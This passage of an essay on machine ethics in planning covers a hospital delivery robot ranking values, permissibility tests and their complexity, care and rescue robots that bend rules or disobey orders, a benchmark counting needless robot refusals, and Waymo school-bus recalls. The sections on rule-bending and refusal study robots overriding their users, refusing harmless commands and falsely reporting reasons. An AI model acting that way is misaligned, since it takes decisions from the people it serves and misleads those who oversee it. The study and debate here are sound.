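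Slutsky's example raises the same difficulty because its single rule covers harm to "humans or property". To score a broken leg and a broken fence on one scale, somebody must decide how many broken fences equal a broken leg. If the law leaves that decision to the manufacturer, the top rule will contain the trade-off that Wongpiromsarn objects to. Separate rules, with harm to humans ranked first, would avoid this trade-off.

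Adding a rule near the top of the rulebook is also harder than adding one at the bottom. A regulator may discover after a few years that no rule forbids blocking ambulances. Ranking such a rule below passenger comfort would be pointless, but if the regulator inserts it near the top, the guarantee no longer applies, and the ranking of some plans may reverse. Every manufacturer would then have to test its cars again.

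## A hospital delivery robot is blocked on its way to surgery

A robot is carrying blood through a hospital when it finds people standing in the corridor. It can ask them to move and wait until they do, or it can sound an air horn, which clears the corridor at once but annoys everybody. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) uses this robot to show how a planner can rank values. The ranking resembles a rulebook, except that a plan either satisfies or violates each value, with no partial scores. An operator can move the robot's own goal up the ranking when a delivery is urgent.

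### Values that cover the whole plan

The robot's model contains three actions. Moving takes the robot to its destination if nobody is in the way. Asking clears the corridor but makes the fact "delayed" true. Sounding the horn also clears the corridor, but it makes "annoyed" true, and also "dangerous" if the robot is next to an operating theatre.

Grandi and colleagues write values and goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about how facts change over time. G means "at every moment", F means "at some moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

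| Place in the ranking | Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 | G ¬dangerous | The robot never does anything dangerous |
| Priority 2 | G ¬annoyed | The robot never annoys anybody |
| Goal | F destination | The robot arrives |
| Goal | F (destination ∧ ¬delayed) | The robot arrives without delay |

Statements like these can cover every step of a plan as well as its final state. If a robot parks in front of a fire exit for a minute and then drives off, the final state is the same as if it had never stopped there, but the plan violates the statement "the exit is clear at every moment". The logic can also express rules about order, such as closing an outside door immediately after opening it in cold weather.

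The planner compares plans in lexicographic order. At the first level where two plans satisfy different values, a plan is better if it satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other violates, the planner treats them as incomparable. Another version counts the satisfied values instead, which always gives a ranking or a tie.

Grandi and colleagues call it a moral conflict when no plan satisfies every value, even if some of the values, such as politeness, are not strictly moral. If the robot just satisfied as many values as possible, and could satisfy only one of "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", both choices would score the same. Priority levels prevent this. Weights could too, but in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), a sequel that covers several agents, Grandi, Lorini and Parker avoid them so that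 many lesser values cannot override safety.

A number called the degree of morality sets where the robot's goals rank among its values. With two levels of values, the number can be 1, 2 or 3. At 1 the goals come first, at 2 they come between danger and annoyance, and at 3 they come last.

### The ordinary delivery and the urgent one

| Delivery | Degree of morality | Order of priorities | Chosen plan |
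|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | Danger, annoyance, goals | Ask, then move |
| Urgent | 2 | Danger, goals, annoyance | Horn, then move |
| Urgent, beside the theatre | 2 | Danger, goals, annoyance | Ask, then move |

On an ordinary delivery, neither plan is dangerous, so the planner compares how much they annoy people. Only the horn annoys anyone, so the robot asks. Asking makes it late, but the planner has already chosen based on annoyance.

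During an operation that needs the blood, the operator lowers the degree to 2. The plans still tie on danger, but the planner now compares their goals next. The horn plan meets both goals and the asking plan meets only one, so the robot sounds the horn. Beside the operating theatre, the horn is dangerous. Because the planner compares danger first, the robot asks there, however urgent the delivery is. At degree 1 it would sound the horn even there, so Grandi and colleagues recommend allowing this robot only degrees 2 and 3.

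This makes the planner's choices easy to explain, because a single value or set of values always decides between two plans. The robot asked only because the horn would have been dangerous there.

The name "degree of morality" is misleading, though. Someone who lowers it for an urgent delivery does so to help a patient, which is at least as moral a reason as politeness. The framework treats prompt arrival as a desire that competes with the robot's values. A designer could instead write a value, "if the delivery is urgent, the blood arrives without delay", and rank it between danger and annoyance. Every plan for an ordinary delivery would satisfy this value automatically, so the robot would behave as in the table with no change to its degree of morality. Someone would still have to tell the robot truthfully which deliveries are urgent.

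Another drawback of degree 3 is that it puts avoiding annoyance above both goals, including the goal of arriving at all. If the person in the way could not hear the request, the robot would wait forever rather than sound the horn.

The lack of scores causes another problem. Suppose that on an urgent trip the robot meets one group of people in an ordinary corridor and another outside the theatre. It has to ask the group outside the theatre to move, so it will be late whatever it does in the corridor. Since "delayed" is either true or false, a second delay makes the plan no worse, while sounding the horn would still annoy people. The robot therefore asks both groups to move, and the patient waits longer than necessary. A rulebook that scored each minute of delay would avoid this. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that come in degrees. In the sequel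 they note that an earlier model, by Dennis and colleagues, can at least track repeated violations.

### Six tests for a plan

Ranking plans identifies the best one available, but that plan may still be unacceptable. Lindner and colleagues, whose deontological and utilitarian principles were discussed earlier with the walking frame, define six tests for whether a whole plan is permissible. Each test uses the moral values that a modeller has assigned to actions and facts.

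In the urgent delivery away from the theatre, the robot's plan is "horn, then move" and its only goal is that the blood arrives. For illustration, delivered blood is worth +10, an annoyed person −1 and late blood −4, and every action is neutral in itself. The clock makes the blood late if it hasn't arrived by a certain time. The horn annoys the person but gets the blood there in time, while asking gets it there late, so the final states are worth 9 with the horn, 6 with asking and −4 if the robot does nothing.

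| Test | A plan is permissible if | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | None of its actions is bad in itself | Permitted: the horn is neutral |
| Utilitarian | No reachable final state is worth more | Permitted: 9 is the highest total |
| Do-no-harm | Every bad fact at the end would remain whichever actions the robot left out | Forbidden: without the horn, nobody is annoyed |
| Asimovian | No alternative plan would avoid any of the bad facts at the end | Forbidden: asking annoys nobody |
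| Do-no-instrumental-harm | No bad fact at the end is a means to the goal | Permitted: the annoyance is a side effect |
| Double effect | It passes the deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm tests, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state is worth more than 0 | Permitted: it meets every condition |

The utilitarian test forbids the asking plan, because 6 is less than 9. The do-no-harm test permits it, because the blood would still be late if the robot left out any of its actions. Double effect also permits it, so under that principle the robot may choose either plan.

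The do-no-instrumental-harm test depends on how the modeller describes the horn. To see whether annoyance is a means, we delete "annoyed" from the horn's effects and check whether the robot still reaches its goal. In Grandi and colleagues' model, it does, because the horn clears the corridor directly and annoys people separately. But a horn may clear a corridor because people can't stand the noise. If the modeller writes that the horn annoys people and that annoyed people leave, deleting the annoyance leaves the corridor blocked. The annoyance is then a means, so both this test and double effect forbid the plan, even though the robot would carry it out in the same way under either description.

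Philosophers developed the doctrine of double effect for cases with much higher stakes. Lindner and colleagues apply their tests to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Double effect permits pulling the lever, since the five would survive even if the trolley missed the person on the side track. It forbids the push because the modeller has marked pushing as bad in itself and because the man's death is the means of stopping the trolley. The utilitarian test permits both acts, and the do-no-harm test forbids both.

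The doctrine's last condition is weak in this version because it requires only that the good outweigh the harm, giving a total above zero, and not that the robot needed to do the harm. Suppose the robot is beside the theatre and the modeller values "dangerous" at −20. The horn plan is worth −11, so double effect forbids it. If the modeller raises the value of the delivered blood to 30, the horn plan is worth 9 and double effect permits it, even though asking would give 26. The ranking used by Grandi and colleagues rules out the horn here whatever the blood is worth.

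*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) expresses the doctrine in a richer logic, which engineers can use to build a compliant system from scratch or to check an existing one. Lindner and colleagues object that this version, when applied to plans, doesn't account for effects that several actions cause together.

### Asimov's first law as a planning rule

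Weld and Etzioni mostly left out the inaction clause of Asimov's first law. Lindner and colleagues include it by comparing the plan with everything else the robot could have done, so doing nothing is forbidden if some plan would have prevented a harm. They prove that any plan passing this test also passes the do-no-harm test.

No plan passes the test when the delivery is urgent. Sounding the horn annoys people, which the robot could have avoided by asking them to move. Asking or doing nothing makes the blood late, which the horn would have avoided. The test checks each harm separately, even when avoiding one means accepting another. No plan passes in either trolley problem, for the same reason. If the test were a hard constraint, the planner would find no feasible plan for any of these problems, and the robot would need another rule to choose an action.

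The test also makes the robot responsible for every bad fact it could change. If a patient has dropped a call button and the robot can pick it up, any plan that leaves the button on the floor is impermissible. The robot might manage both jobs on an ordinary delivery, but if the delivery is urgent, stopping for the button could make the blood late, and again no plan would pass.

### Predicting the robot's judgement

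Nurses who share a corridor with such a robot need some idea of how it will judge a new situation. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) studied whether a short explanation is enough. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245. Each participant read a robot's judgement about pulling the lever and a reason for it based on the deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm principle, then rated how likely the robot was to reach various judgements about pushing the man off the bridge.

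People who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot more likely to approve of the push than the other two groups did, so they had evidently inferred something about the principle from one sentence. Some explanations also covered the alternative of leaving the lever alone, but this made no statistically significant difference. The study tested simple principles on a famous pair of dilemmas, so it doesn't show whether people could predict a robot that applied double effect to a twenty-step plan.

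### How hard it is to check a plan

The tests need very different amounts of computing. For the deontological test, a program looks up the value of each action once, so a plan twice as long takes about twice as long to check. The test therefore runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

The do-no-harm test takes more work because the program has to consider actions in combination. Suppose a robot parks two carts in front of a fire door, and either cart alone would block it. If the robot had left out either action, the other cart would still have blocked the door, so checking one action at a time would clear both. The program can tell that the robot caused the harm only by checking what would have happened without both actions. It may have to try every combination of omitted actions, and a plan with n actions has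 2ⁿ of them.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm and double-effect tests are co-NP-complete. For a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof. Here, anyone who knows which actions to leave out can quickly show that the robot caused the harm. A "yes" means that no such set of actions exists, and no known method always establishes this quickly. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in co-NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

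The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains all of co-NP. These tests compare the plan with everything else the robot could have done, not just shortened versions of the same plan. Fifty true-or-false facts have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, calculates that examining that many combinations at a billion per second would take 13 days.

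Many computer scientists had also assumed that some of these hard problems need exponential time, including 3-SAT, the logic puzzle with true-or-false variables that Lindner and colleagues used to prove that the do-no-harm test is hard. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted that assumption for 3-SAT. The do-no-harm test is still co-NP-complete, and a hospital robot gains nothing in practice from the discovery. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out that a similar algorithm from OpenAI amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory.

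Stenseke concludes from such results that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers will have to accept compromises that are "good enough". That is true of a machine that must always find the best plan, but these complexity classes describe only the worst case. Planning without ethics is already PSPACE-complete, yet robots do it every day. Grandi and colleagues show that adding their values leaves planning in the same class. Proving that no better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, but comparing two given plans takes only polynomial time, so a robot can generate a few plans and choose the best of them. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives a different definition of harm, based on causal models. This definition is also hard to apply in the worst case, but the paper suggests that symmetries will make large real cases much easier.

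In *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, Benninger (2018) compared ordinary plans with plans that pass the do-no-harm test, using puzzles in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. The player can crush a cat, or cause a crash by leaving a crate on a railway line. In the two largest puzzles, an ordinary planner found a five-step plan that killed the cat. The shortest plan found that passed the test had 22 steps. Each step can be kept or left out, which gives 4,194,304 combinations.

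A planner that tested only finished plans took less than a second on one of these puzzles and more than 13 minutes on the other. Three versions that also tested unfinished plans ran out of time on the slow one after an hour. The slow puzzle included a train crash that the player could not prevent, and the planner had to go through every combination to establish that the crash was not the player's fault. The 22-step plan for the fast puzzle ended with no bad facts to investigate. A hospital is more like the slow puzzle, because somebody there is always in pain for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot.

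Krarup and colleagues use a simpler definition that avoids the combinations. Under it, a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and was a direct effect of one of the plan's actions. Their program adds a marker to the model that records when an action produces a bad fact, and an ordinary planner can then search for a plan that ends without such harm. However, the definition misses indirect harm. If a robot unplugs a blood fridge to recharge itself and the blood spoils an hour later, "spoiled" is not an effect of unplugging unless the modeller has listed it as one.

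### Who labels the facts, and whether the model is right

Every result so far depends on labels the modeller chose. If the modeller had labelled sounding the horn as bad in itself, the deontological and double-effect tests would have forbidden the urgent plan. Lindner and colleagues deliberately do not require an action's label to match the labels of its effects, because in deontological ethics an act can be wrong whatever its effects. They leave it to the modeller to keep the labels consistent where that matters.

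The modeller can also forget something. The robot's model rates the horn as dangerous only beside an operating theatre, so it rates it as merely annoying outside a ward full of heart patients. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) point out another problem, with adding up values, in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*. If an injury is worth −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death, which does not match most people's intuition. Grandi and colleagues leave open whether people should set the values or the robot should learn them. Doctors and nurses know which noises are dangerous where, but like the specialists for whom Zhong and colleagues built their system, they would probably need an engineer's help to put that knowledge into the planner.

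Perfect labels don't help if the robot is wrong about where it is. Suppose the hospital turns a side room into a temporary theatre and nobody updates the map. In the robot's model, the horn is still safe there, so on an urgent delivery the robot sounds it outside an operation. Its explanation afterwards is that nothing dangerous happened.

The framework assumes that the robot knows its surroundings, that only the robot changes them and that the result of every action is certain, so it cannot represent a 10% chance that the map is out of date. With the illustrative values for the urgent delivery, and −20 for danger, a robot that maximised the average outcome would sound the horn at 10% risk, since 9 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 is more than the 6 for asking. It would ask only if the chance exceeded 15%. Few surgeons would accept that much risk, but a robot that refused to sound the horn whenever there was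 any chance of an error would never sound it.

People in the corridor are also less predictable than the model assumes. In their sequel, Grandi and colleagues let other agents act too, and compare plans by their best or worst possible outcome, but neither comparison always helps. If several agents could empty a bin, a robot that considers only the best outcome has no reason to do it, because another agent might. If the robot considers only the worst outcome, it may find every plan equally bad. In another example, a robot shares toys between two children who can undo whatever it does.

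Grandi and colleagues therefore also ask whether the robot would be to blame. The robot is actively to blame if its plan ensures that a value is violated whatever the others do, as when it sounds the horn beside the theatre. It is passively to blame if, given what the others do, it could have prevented the violation but didn't, as when nobody empties the bin. Passive blame gives the robot a reason to empty the bin, but the sequel still assumes perfect information and the same values for everybody.

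Kolker and colleagues use probabilities instead. For each possible outcome of a plan, their planner checks whether, in hindsight, another choice would have been less likely to violate a moral theory. It favours plans that are unlikely to end in this kind of regret. Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. In this example, Hal has an 84% chance of dying if he waits two hours for his next supply. If he takes Carla's insulin, he and Carla each have a 25% chance of dying. A similar method could take account of an outdated map or a visitor who ignores the robot's request, if someone could estimate how often these things happen on the ward. As of 2022, Grandi and colleagues had not yet tried their own model on a robot, but they listed simple robotics trials among their next steps.

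## A care robot bends a rule or refuses an order

An elderly woman who lives alone tells her care robot not to follow her into the bathroom. The robot has to obey until she withdraws the instruction. If she falls and loses consciousness, she can't withdraw it, so the rule that protects her privacy keeps the robot outside when she needs help.

Ramanayake and Nallur, in *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, simulated this case at University College Dublin. The home is a grid of 13 by 13 squares. The robot follows the resident and records her daily activities, which may reveal cognitive problems. It can see three squares away but not through walls, and when it loses sight of her it heads for the place where it last saw her. Three rules restrict it:

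- It may not enter a room that the resident has put off limits until she lifts the ban.
- It must move away when she tells it to.
- It may not go to its charging station while its battery is above 25%.

An extra component can propose exceptions to the rules. For each possible action, one module lists the rules it would break, and another scores its effect on the resident's autonomy, her wellbeing and the robot's availability (its battery). Obeying an instruction scores 1 for autonomy, disobeying scores −0.7 and physically restraining her scores −1. The component then finds the three most similar cases in a store of expert opinions and takes a vote among them on whether the action is acceptable. It also considers the robot's "character", a setting from 1 to 10 for each value. Ramanayake and Nallur set wellbeing to 9, and autonomy and availability to 3.

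While the resident is out of sight, her wellbeing score is

W = 2 / (1 + e^(k(T − 30)/2)) − 1

where T is the time since the robot last saw her, in steps of 30 seconds. The 30 stands for 15 minutes, which is the average bathroom visit of 10 minutes plus one standard deviation of 5. The score falls through zero at that point, and k sets how steeply. For a healthy resident, k is 0.12 if she has had no emergencies and 0.73 if she has had three.

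### Five visits to the bathroom

Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with one that only followed the rules and with a utilitarian one that added up the scores. The times below are approximate and start when the resident enters the bathroom.

| Visit | Rules only | Sum of scores | Rules with exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| She never comes out | Stays out | Goes in after 2 hours | Goes in after 15 minutes |
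| She comes out after 20 minutes | Stays out | Stays out | Goes in after 15 minutes |
| 10 minutes, robot's battery at 8% | Waits, then charges | Leaves to charge at once | Waits, charges, then checks on her |
| 10 minutes, three past emergencies | Stays out | Goes in after 35 minutes | Goes in after 5 minutes |

The second visit is the best case for exceptions, since the rule-following robot would wait outside forever. The utilitarian robot's delay is little evidence about utilitarianism, because it results from the numbers used to score the options. Going in scores −0.7 for autonomy and a fixed 0.7 for wellbeing, for a total of 0. Staying out scores 1 + W, and W never quite reaches −1, so staying out scores higher until the difference is too small for the program to register.

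On the third visit, the robot walked in on a resident who was fine. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that this violated her autonomy "without any gain". They count the fifth visit as a success, but it is listed as lasting only ten minutes, so entering achieved nothing then either. (The timings need some care, since the utilitarian robot goes in long after such a visit would have ended.) The wellbeing formula can't explain the early entry either. Five minutes into the visit, it gives this resident a score of almost 1, against about 0.5 for someone with no past emergencies. The stored expert cases, which a single elder-care practitioner had validated, presumably led the robot to enter.

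Five hand-built visits can't show how often the robot would intrude. If visits followed a bell curve with this average and spread, about 16% would last longer than 15 minutes. If a resident used the bathroom six times a day, the robot would then come in about once a day. If she had one serious fall there a year, the robot would make about 350 needless entries for each useful one.

A robot in a real home could avoid many of those entries. The simulated robot can only wait, go in or leave to charge, and cannot knock. Calling through the door would resolve most long visits in seconds, and phoning a neighbour might resolve the rest.

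### Why a robot might need to contest its rules

The argument behind the simulation comes from *Immune Moral Models?* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2021). Designers can guarantee that a rule-following machine behaves well only if they can foresee every situation it will meet, which is possible in a small closed system but not in a home. Adding rules also makes conflicts between them more likely. Exceptions written in advance, such as letting the robot enter if the resident has not moved for ten minutes, don't solve the problem because somebody still has to think of each one.

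People whose jobs have the same problem sometimes break a rule intentionally to promote the welfare of others. Morrison named this pro-social rule breaking in a 2006 workplace study. For example, a lecturer might waive the penalty for late work after a death in the student's family. Ramanayake and colleagues want machines to have a similar ability, learned partly from experience, to challenge their designers' rules. They add that repeated challenges to the same rule would show designers that it needs rewriting.

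In a study of when people break rules, 156 people imagined allocating Covid-19 vaccines. The official schedule put high-risk groups first, but giving some doses to local celebrities might persuade sceptics to get vaccinated. Respondents were willing to postpone vaccination for an average of 50% of the people who would have to wait when those people faced a low risk, 35% at medium risk and 22% at high risk. The share of sceptics that the celebrities had to win over didn't differ significantly between the risk levels.

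Ramanayake and colleagues conclude that a machine should break a rule only when the harm is low and the gain is high, much like the proportionality condition on the hospital shortcut. The survey only moderately supports this. Respondents had to enter a number between 1 and 100, so nobody could refuse to postpone anyone, and what people would do with vaccines is weak evidence for what a robot should do outside a bathroom.

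A robot that contests its rules also has to work out whom the exception affects. When a telepresence robot makes a video call in a resident's own room, the call affects her and the relative on the screen, but in the lounge it also affects everyone the camera can see. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *Pro-Social Rule Breaking as a Benchmark of Ethical Intelligence in Socio-Technical Systems*, propose a second test in which the resident disappears into the bedroom of another patient who dislikes having the robot there. Going in would override that patient's wishes, even though that patient may be in no danger. They suggest varying both tests, for example with a resident who has walked unsteadily all day or who has Alzheimer's disease, because the right moment to go in depends on the person.

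### When exceptions swallow the rule

Telling a care robot to "stay out of the bathroom unless going in would be better" protects a resident no more than telling it to "do whatever is best". The same problem arises in rule utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if it follows the rules that would do the most good. *Just Following the Rules* presents it as a dilemma. A moral system appears incoherent if it makes us follow its rules even when breaking them would better serve its own values. If it allows an exception in every such case, it collapses into a system without rules.

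The usual reply is that people judge badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* compares a stop sign with a yield sign. A yield sign lets drivers decide whether they need to stop. A stop sign wastes some time at empty junctions, but it prevents crashes by drivers who would have decided wrongly. The entry allows exceptions to the stop sign under definite conditions, such as a medical emergency in which the driver can cross safely.

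A robot outside a closed door has very little information to judge by, which favours a fixed rule about when it may enter. A fixed rule also helps the resident trust the robot. If she can't predict when it will come in, she may start locking the door, and then nobody can reach her quickly after a fall.

Asking for reasons can also keep an exception from weakening the rule. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes justified exceptions from plain violations. A robot guide dog makes a justified exception if its owner tells it to cross on green and it backs away from a car running the red light. It would do the same unobserved, and it can give a reason that its owner would accept. A house robot commits a plain violation if its owner tells it to fetch a third beer and it goes off to recharge instead because the owner may be too drunk to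 notice. Under this scheme, whoever enforces the rule waives the penalty for the guide dog and imposes it on the house robot, but the duty to obey still applies to both.

The scheme depends on the robot reporting its reasons honestly. The house robot could falsely claim that it was worried about its owner's drinking, and an observer could not distinguish that motive from its real one. A log of the battery level and the scores at the time would help. Slavkovik and colleagues have not built the system, and argue that a toy version would have taught them no more than analysing the concepts did.

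Ramanayake and colleagues' robot is harder to fit into this scheme because its exceptions come from a vote among similar cases, so a resident couldn't read the conditions for them beforehand. One compromise would be to let the learned component trigger only mild actions, such as knocking or calling a care worker, and to let the robot enter only when a written condition is met.

### Leaving one rescue for another

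A robot may also have a good reason to do something other than what it was told. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) studied this in a simulated search and rescue. A user orders a vehicle to rescue John, but two other victims, Sheila and Max, are also waiting. Sheila is closer than John, and hazard zones lie along the direct route. Each victim can be rescued only before a deadline. All five versions of the vehicle use the same planner and differ only in when they may change the plan on the way.

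| Version | What it does in the example | Assigned victim rescued, in 1,000 random scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Drives to John through the hazards | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Turns aside for Sheila through the hazards, too late for John | 63.3% |
| Deontic | Avoids the hazards and rescues John | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Avoids the hazards but turns aside for Sheila, too late for John | 50.7% |
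| Dutiful | Avoids the hazards, rescues John, then picks up Max | 81.1% |

The dutiful version makes a detour only if doing so breaks no rule, raises the utility score, and leaves the vehicle able to complete the assigned rescue afterwards. The percentages come from runs in which hazard zones did not slow the vehicle. When they did, the amoral version's success rate fell to 72.6%, below the deontic version's 81.3%, because the forbidden route was often also the slow one.

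The utilitarian vehicle falls short mainly because it doesn't look far enough ahead, though Muñoz-Avila and colleagues take the results to show the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning. It gains 100 points for each person delivered to safety and 50 for each person on board, and loses 100 for each death and some for time and hazards. It compares its current score with its score at the moment it would pick Sheila up. If she is five moves away, the detour adds 50 and subtracts about 5, so the vehicle goes. The comparison leaves out John's death, which comes later. The dutiful version rescued an average of 1.54 people per run and the utilitarian-deontic one 1.36. A vehicle that maximised rescues would have rescued at least as many people as one that put its orders first.

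The amoral vehicle's perfect score also suggests a problem with the ban on hazard zones. The deontic and dutiful versions lost almost one assigned victim in five, although driving through a hazard zone in these runs took no extra time and did no damage. None of the three vehicles that observe the ban can make an exception to save a life, so they have the same fault as the care robot that waits outside the bathroom.

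The condition that protects John could also cause harm in a care home. A dutiful robot bringing a resident her four o'clock tea would drive past somebody lying on the floor if stopping would make the tea late. This problem can't arise in the simulation because every assigned task there is a rescue, which also means that no vehicle is ordered to do something harmful in itself.

### Seven ways to answer an order

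*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) focuses on harmful orders, such as telling a household robot to carry boiling oil near children. Its Empathic Ethical Disobedience benchmark simulates a robot that receives a series of commands and sees only a noisy estimate of each one's risk. The robot can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: bluntly, with an explanation, with an explanation that expresses concern, or with an explanation that offers a safer option. Asking for clarification halves the noise in its next estimate.

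The main safety measure is the share of risky commands that the robot obeyed and that then caused harm, so obeying a risky command without causing harm doesn't count. The benchmark also records refusals per episode and the simulated user's trust, from 0 to 1. A robot that obeyed every command caused harm on 70.2% of risky ones. A robot that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 25.8%.

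Robots trained by trial and reward did much better. Kuzmenko and Shvai tested four versions, first with the kinds of simulated user from training, then in stress tests with unfamiliar users and disturbances such as noisier risk estimates.

| Trained robot | Harm, normal / stress | Refusals per episode | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% / 9.9% | 14.2 / 27.9 | 0.94 / 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9% / 11.4% | 16.6 / 25.5 | 0.97 / 0.56 |
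| Blocked from obeying high-risk commands | 1.3% / 8.3% | 15.6 / 31.2 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
| With a budget for violations | 1.5% / 8.9% | 16.9 / 30.1 | 0.97 / 0.46 |

According to the paper's abstract, blocking eliminates unsafe compliance, but rates of 1.3% and 8.3% remain. In the stress tests, the robots refused far more often but also caused more harm, so the extra refusals were poorly targeted. Without the options to ask and to propose alternatives, the standard robot's harm rate in normal tests rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and its F1 score, which measures how well a robot refuses when it should and only then, fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

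In a separate comparison, the fixed-threshold robot refused 10.6 times per episode, and 91% of its refusals were justified, which leaves about one needless refusal per episode. A trained robot cut harm from 25.8% to 0.5%, but it refused 19.2 times per episode with 78% justified, which leaves about four needless refusals. Whether a refusal counts as justified depends partly on the simulated user's trust and mood, as well as on the danger.

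The trust figures come from a survey of 54 people, mostly in Ukraine and aged 18 to 24. They read about ten risky requests and rated their trust in the robot's responses on a scale from 1 to 7. Obedience scored 2.84, a refusal that expressed concern 6.11, and a refusal that offered an alternative 6.20. All ten requests were clearly dangerous, so the survey can't show how people react when a robot refuses something harmless, or how older people would react to a refusal at home.

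### Whose risk it is

A robot that refuses to carry boiling oil near children protects people who had no say in the order and only somewhat inconveniences the user. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) gives students a harder case, asking whether a robot should step in when an older person who might fall wants to walk about at home. Here the danger is mostly to the person giving the order, and competent adults take such risks every day. The benchmark would describe both orders with a single risk number.

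People in elder care seem to want robots to leave decisions to residents. In the interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), residents, relatives and staff agreed that residents' autonomy should come before care. A relative said that a robot should encourage a resident to go to therapy: "It should motivate but not decide." Safety was an exception, and came before autonomy when staff might be unable to find a resident who had made her own way back to her room. Even then, the study encourages designers to look for a solution that keeps her safe without taking away her sense of independence.

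Such a solution is easy to find for the walk. The robot can mention the wet floor, walk beside her and call for help if she falls. Blocking the doorway would be much harder to defend, and Ramanayake and Nallur likewise score physical restraint as worse than disobedience. Dementia makes the judgement harder because a resident may understand the risk in the morning but not in the evening, and these simulations don't test whether a robot could tell.

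A care robot that overrides people whenever it is in doubt will intrude often, because doubtful cases come up every day and emergencies perhaps once a year. A resident who has had enough of the intrusions can switch the robot off, and she then loses its protection in an emergency. That risk counts against such a policy, even though obeying the wrong order can kill somebody and entering a bathroom can't. Simulation is a good way to discover that a rule fails when somebody collapses, since nobody would stage real falls. Only a trial in real homes could count the needless entries, the missed emergencies and the robots that residents switched off.

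A resident can also settle much of this herself by telling the robot to knock after fifteen minutes and come in if she doesn't answer. The robot then has her permission to enter, and on most long visits she will answer the knock and it won't need to. But her instruction covers only the emergency she thought of, so if she has had a stroke and calls out that she is fine, the robot will stay outside.

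## Robotaxis on public roads and the laws on rule-breaking

Robotaxis already carry passengers among people who never agreed to share the road with them, and some of the conflicts described so far have occurred in service. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, which runs driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. When Waymo recalls its cars, it must report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These reports briefly describe which decision went wrong and how the company changed the software. Few public documents contain as much detail about a commercial planner's priorities, although Waymo writes the reports itself and leaves out the formulas.

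Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. In most of its recent troubles, its cars broke rules but didn't hit anyone.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car had come out of a side street and driven past such a bus. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, according to a regulator's email to the company (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

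Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025 the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. This software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car then drove on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

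Two reasonable rules conflicted, and the car wrongly put making way for a bus ahead of staying stopped. The features for making way were older than the August release, but they had not caused this behaviour before because the cars had not mistaken a bus that was loading children for one that was trying to leave. A bad ranking in a planner can go unnoticed for a long time if the two rules never apply at once. Waymo corrected the ranking, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault but no collisions.

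Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November and said it believed they now did better than human drivers around school buses. However, the Austin district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

A later incident had a different cause, a false answer from a remote assistant. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop, as the rule required, for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The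 assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them while the robotaxi was waiting.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

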